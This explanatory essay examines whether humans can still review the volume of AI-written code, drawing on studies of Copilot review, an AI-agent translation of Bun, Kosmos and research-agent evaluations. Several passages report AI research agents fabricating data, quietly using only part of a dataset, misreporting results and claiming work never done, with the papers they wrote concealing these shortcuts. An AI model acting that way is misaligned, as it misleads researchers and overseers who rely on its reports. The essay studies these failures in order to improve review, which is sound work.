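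In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose giving AI a larger role, with reviewers supervising AI agents and people making the key decisions. They list automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, among the problems still to solve. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own comments. This would keep the AI review from influencing the person's search, but their experiment did not test it, and it would not save reading time.

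Larger studies of AI reviewers in everyday use have measured workload and speed, not missed defects. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied the introduction of GitHub's Copilot reviewer in 3,937 Python projects. They compared 689 maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who did not, from March 2024 to February 2026.

After adoption, maintainers handled about 10 percent more pull requests, and each pull request received about 14 percent more review comments. Pull requests from people added roughly 14 percent fewer lines. The number of pull requests from people rose at first but later fell below the comparison group's, while the number from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules, for example to update software packages, and AI agents submitted only 1.7 percent of all pull requests.

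Xu and colleagues also compared how quickly maintainers merged pull requests. Their baseline was all pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, from both people and automated accounts. At any given moment, maintainers were about 4 percent more likely to merge a person's pull request that Copilot had reviewed than one in the baseline, and about 21 percent less likely to merge a Copilot-reviewed one from an automated account. Because the baseline mixes the two sources, these differences may partly reflect who submitted the pull request rather than Copilot's review. Across all pull requests, Copilot's advantage in speed shrank by only about 2 percent each time the number of added lines doubled.

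Xu and colleagues treat faster merging as greater efficiency and merge rates as a rough indicator of quality. But a maintainer might merge sooner because Copilot had caught the defects, or because Copilot's approval made a careful reading seem unnecessary. The smaller changes modestly help anyone trying to keep within a size limit, though maintainers who handle 10 percent more pull requests may have less time to read each one.

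## What do the limits imply for AI-written research code?

Someone who reads 200 lines an hour for four hours a day, about the practical maximum in IBM's early guidance, covers 800 lines. In one recent project, a group of AI agents wrote that much in 37 seconds at their fastest. The engineer in charge relied mainly on tests and automated reviewers. Those checks work less well for research code, where a program with a mistake can run normally and produce a believable wrong result.

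### Half a million lines in 11 days

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI system, worked at once, and the job took 11 days. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Reading that many lines at the old limit takes:

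535,496 ÷ 200 = about 2,680 hours

2,680 ÷ (11 days × 4 hours) = about 61 people

One person reading four hours a day would need 669 days. These figures use the size of the original code. The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, and it would have taken 115 people to read them in the 11 days, though he doesn't say whether that total includes comments. Someone comparing the two versions side by side would have to read both.

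Bun is not research code, and a translation is unusually easy to check because the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner also read "a lot of the code" himself, partly to see whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. He merged the translation once every test passed on all platforms.

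Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the released Claude Code program. This supports Sumner's statement that the new version is in everyday use, but doesn't show how many mistakes it has.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it. In one, a line that adds a file to a list sat inside an assertion, a check that programmers use during development. Zig runs the contents of an assertion in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent leaves them out of the released version. The development version worked and the two lines look almost identical, so a reader comparing them could easily approve the translation.

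The regressions that Sumner describes in detail caused problems that users could see: crashes, an error message or a stray letter on the screen.

### A measured size for AI-written research code

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research system of the same name. Given a dataset and a research goal, the system alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code in 166 separate analyses, or about 250 lines each. The table shows how long a person would need to read that code.

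| Code to read | Lines | Hours at 200 lines an hour | Days at four hours a day | Hours at 1,000 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, lines added | 1,009,272 | 5,046 | 1,262 | 1,009 |
| Bun, original code | 535,496 | 2,677 | 669 | 535 |
| One Kosmos run | 42,000 | 210 | 53 | 42 |
| One Kosmos analysis | 253 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

A research group that started one run a day would need 53 people to read all the code. The figure, from the system's developers, covers every analysis, including those that contributed nothing to the final reports. A single experiment in a tidy repository could involve far less code.

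Reading an analysis can also take much of the time needed to redo it. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one such analysis. Reading its 250 lines at the old limit takes 76 minutes, almost two thirds as long. If their assumption is about right, writing a second analysis from scratch is a realistic alternative to reading the first.

### What Anthropic reports about its own code

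AI developers face the same limits on review in their own work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

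If a colleague needed half an hour to read an engineer's daily code in 2024, eight times as much code would take four hours at the same speed. Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck and now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they can be merged. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents.

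That test provides little evidence about research code. The bugs had already caused incidents, so they were the kind that someone eventually notices. A script that a researcher runs once and never proposes to merge would not go through this review. Anthropic also warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but the number of lines is what matters for reviewers.

### Mistakes that crash nothing

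Many mistakes in research code change a result without causing any visible failure. The table gives three invented examples.

| Mistake | Correct result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the test cases were also in the training data | 70% accuracy on new cases | 76% accuracy |
| The code reports overall accuracy instead of the share of sick patients found, and the model calls all 100 patients healthy when 5 are sick | 0% of sick patients found | 95% accuracy |
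| Someone has swapped the labels of the treatment and control columns | 3 percentage points fewer deaths with treatment | 3 percentage points more deaths with treatment |

The first example is a case of leaked test data. A model may have memorised the cases it trained on, so its score on them doesn't show how well it handles new ones. If a share s of the test cases has leaked:

reported accuracy = (1 − s) × accuracy on new cases + s × accuracy on leaked cases

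If a fifth of the cases are leaked and the score is 100 percent on those and 70 percent on the rest, the overall score is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76 percent, a plausible result.

Tests catch fewer of these mistakes because a test compares the program's output with a known answer. Sumner could get that answer from the old version of Bun, while a researcher runs an experiment because nobody knows the answer yet. A researcher can still test parts of the code, but only for mistakes someone has already thought of. For example, they can try the metric on five cases worked out by hand, or have the program stop if any case appears in both the training and the test data.

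Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, addressed the lack of a known answer by building an artificial task with a known best score. They secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, then gave the task to two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, even a perfect method would score only 70 percent on the full test set.

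In one of 20 runs, a system called Agent Laboratory reported 71 percent, which was above the best possible score. Luo and colleagues inspected its code and found that it had used only part of the data. In another run, the system had invented its own data to save time, but the 66 percent it reported was below the maximum and looked unremarkable. The papers it wrote about these runs mentioned neither shortcut. In ordinary research, the best possible score is unknown, so 71 percent would have looked normal too.

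Luo and colleagues also found a fault that is hard to see in the code of any one experiment. Both systems favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor. To test for this, the researchers took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. This would have made no difference if the systems had chosen properly.

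Picking the method with the best test score inflates the reported result. Suppose five methods are each 70 percent accurate, and a system tests each on 100 cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so if the methods' errors are unrelated, the best of the five will score about 75 percent on average. A reviewer who reads every line of the winning experiment won't find this problem, because it comes from how the system picked the winner.

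Luo and colleagues then used an AI model to judge whether a project had one of these faults. It was right 51 percent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent when also given the code and the logs of what the system had done. The test used 2025 models and no human readers, so it doesn't measure how many faults a person would find. The results suggest that the evidence is often in the code and logs but not in the paper.

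### What studies of AI research agents have checked

In the most thorough recent study, people reviewed all the code that the agents committed, but the worst problems were outside that code. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results as conference submissions.

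The agents did all the engineering without human help, including literature searches, repairs to crashing machines and hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both graders criticised the choice of data. Inspecting the code for defects would not have fixed either problem, because code can correctly carry out a badly designed experiment.

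Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to improve their results. In five cases, a subordinate agent made up or misreported a result, and the coordinating agent, which had been instructed to double-check, caught it each time. However, the review was designed to find misrepresentation, so its clean result doesn't show that the code was free of ordinary mistakes. The study also had only two main runs and a third that repeated one question with a different model, which is too few to show how often such problems occur.

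In the study, an additional experiment briefly seemed to overturn the agent's main finding, so the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It might not have checked if an error had supported the finding.

Earlier agents did much worse. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a set of 201 research tasks, reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 percent of cases. Its models are old and its tasks differ from those of Kirgis and colleagues, so the two studies can't be used to measure progress. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about wrong numbers in AI-written papers, cites a study by Kim and colleagues that recorded 114 failures of research integrity. In most of them, the agents claimed work they never did or reported numbers that contradicted their own records.

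A reader looking for defects in the code could easily miss such failures, because the code may be correct even though the paper is wrong. Comparing each number in the paper with the program's saved output is quicker and more likely to catch them. Reviewers of the finished paper often can't make this comparison. *RECLAIM* (2026) points out that evaluating AI research systems by reviewing their manuscripts doesn't check whether the results hold.

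### Rerunning the code and redoing the analysis

Much research code is also easier to check because it is short-lived, so a reviewer can ignore most problems that only make it harder to understand or modify. The exception is a script that later experiments build on, since they may repeat its mistakes.

Rerunning the code now takes little effort. In 2024, AI systems given a published paper's code and data could reproduce its results about 20 percent of the time, according to Anthropic, and fifteen months later they had nearly mastered the test. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues wrote a single script that reproduces every result in the paper. Rerunning confirms that the reported numbers come from the code, but it can't establish that the code is right, because a program with leaked test data will report the same 76 percent every time.

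Redoing the analysis without looking at the original code is a stronger check. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to do this for statements from three Kosmos reports, using their own analyses or a search of the literature. The scientists had no access to the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
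|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

About one in seven data-analysis statements failed the check. Some failures may come from coding mistakes and others from reasonable differences in method. The weakest statements were interpretations, which again suggests that correct code would not have been enough.

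A second analysis, like a second reviewer, is a good check only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Analysts who go wrong for unrelated reasons will usually get different wrong answers. But if someone mislabelled a column before either analyst received the data, both will make the same mistake. Two AI agents built on the same model may also share misunderstandings that a person would not have.

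A result can also fail when someone applies it elsewhere. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the target performance gap, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The code was not necessarily defective, and reading it would probably not have revealed this limitation.

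### Can people still read everything?

The Bun and Kosmos cases involve too much code for anyone to claim credibly that people had read all of it carefully. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact limit. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, a speed at which the older evidence gives little reason to trust a review, the code from one Kosmos run would take more than ten days to read.

Whether inspection is practical depends on the size of the project. A 2,000-line experiment takes ten hours to read at the old limit of 200 lines an hour, which is reasonable if an important result depends on it. Kosmos was built to run many analyses in parallel, so it may be a poor guide to how much code a researcher with a coding agent produces in a week. To extend the conclusion to research in general, we would need to know how large ordinary AI-written experiments are, how many each researcher runs, and how long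 people now spend reading them.

The loss from not reading all the code may also be smaller than it sounds. In Paulk's course data, developers who kept their reviews to 200 lines an hour still missed almost half of the defects in their own C programs. Reading everything would catch many mistakes but would not guarantee a correct result.

People can still read a random sample, much as Sumner read parts of the Bun translation to check on the AI reviewers. If someone reads 30 randomly chosen analyses of the 166 in a Kosmos run and finds no serious mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 10 percent of the analyses contain one, provided they would have noticed every serious mistake. If they would have noticed only half, the limit rises to about 19 percent. Reading the sample takes 38 hours, and it is better evidence of the system's general reliability than of whether any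 particular result is correct.

### Do the old limits apply to research code?

200 lines an hour may not be the right limit for AI-written research code, because the older evidence came from software such as operating systems, course exercises and a text editor, which have little in common with a data analysis.

The right review speed could also vary widely within one analysis. Code that draws charts is often repetitive, and an error there may be obvious in the chart. But a single line that joins two tables can determine which patients a study counts, and checking it may take half an hour of looking at the data.

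Reading speed may still matter, however. The older studies give some evidence that people find modestly fewer mistakes when they read faster, but they can't show how large the difference would be for AI-written research code. To measure the difference, researchers would have to plant mistakes such as leaked test data in real analysis scripts, set the reading speed and count how many mistakes people find.

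### Reading only the lines that decide a result

Another response is to start from a reported number and trace it back through the code, checking the metric, the split between training and test data, any filters and the columns they use. Reviewers can skip chart formatting, progress messages and abandoned experiments. Kosmos makes this easier by linking each statement to the analysis or paper behind it. The three reports the scientists checked had an average of 18 data-analysis statements each. If every statement had its own 250-line analysis, reading the code behind one report would take about 23 hours, compared with 210 hours for all the code from the run.

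A shorter list also leaves time to read more slowly. Suppose 200 lines of a 2,000-line experiment decide its main result. Reading the whole program at 200 lines an hour takes ten hours, while reading those 200 lines at 50 an hour takes four. Which approach finds more of the mistakes that affect the result depends on where the mistakes are:

share found = share of such mistakes in the chosen lines × effectiveness at the slower speed

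On the illustrative curve from earlier sections, a reader finds 50 percent of the defects at 200 lines an hour and 94 percent at 50. At those rates, the four-hour reading does better if the chosen lines contain more than 53 percent of the mistakes that affect the result. If 30 percent of defects are invisible at any speed, as in the flatter version of the curve, a reader finds only 68 percent at 50 lines an hour, and the chosen lines must contain at least 74 percent of those mistakes. Both thresholds are guesses, because no study has measured detection at 50 lines an hour.

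In Luo and colleagues' examples, this method would catch the code that used only part of the data or invented new data, because that code leads directly to the reported score the reader is tracing. Choosing the best test score among several experiments happens outside the winning experiment, so the reader would also need the records of the losing experiments to catch it. The reader would also miss a mistake in the original data file unless they opened the file.

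The method also depends on someone choosing the right lines to read. If the agent that wrote the code chooses them, it may leave out a step it misunderstood. Researchers could test how well people choose lines by using past errors that are known to have changed a result. They would ask people who don't know where the error is to mark the lines they would read, then count how often those lines include it.
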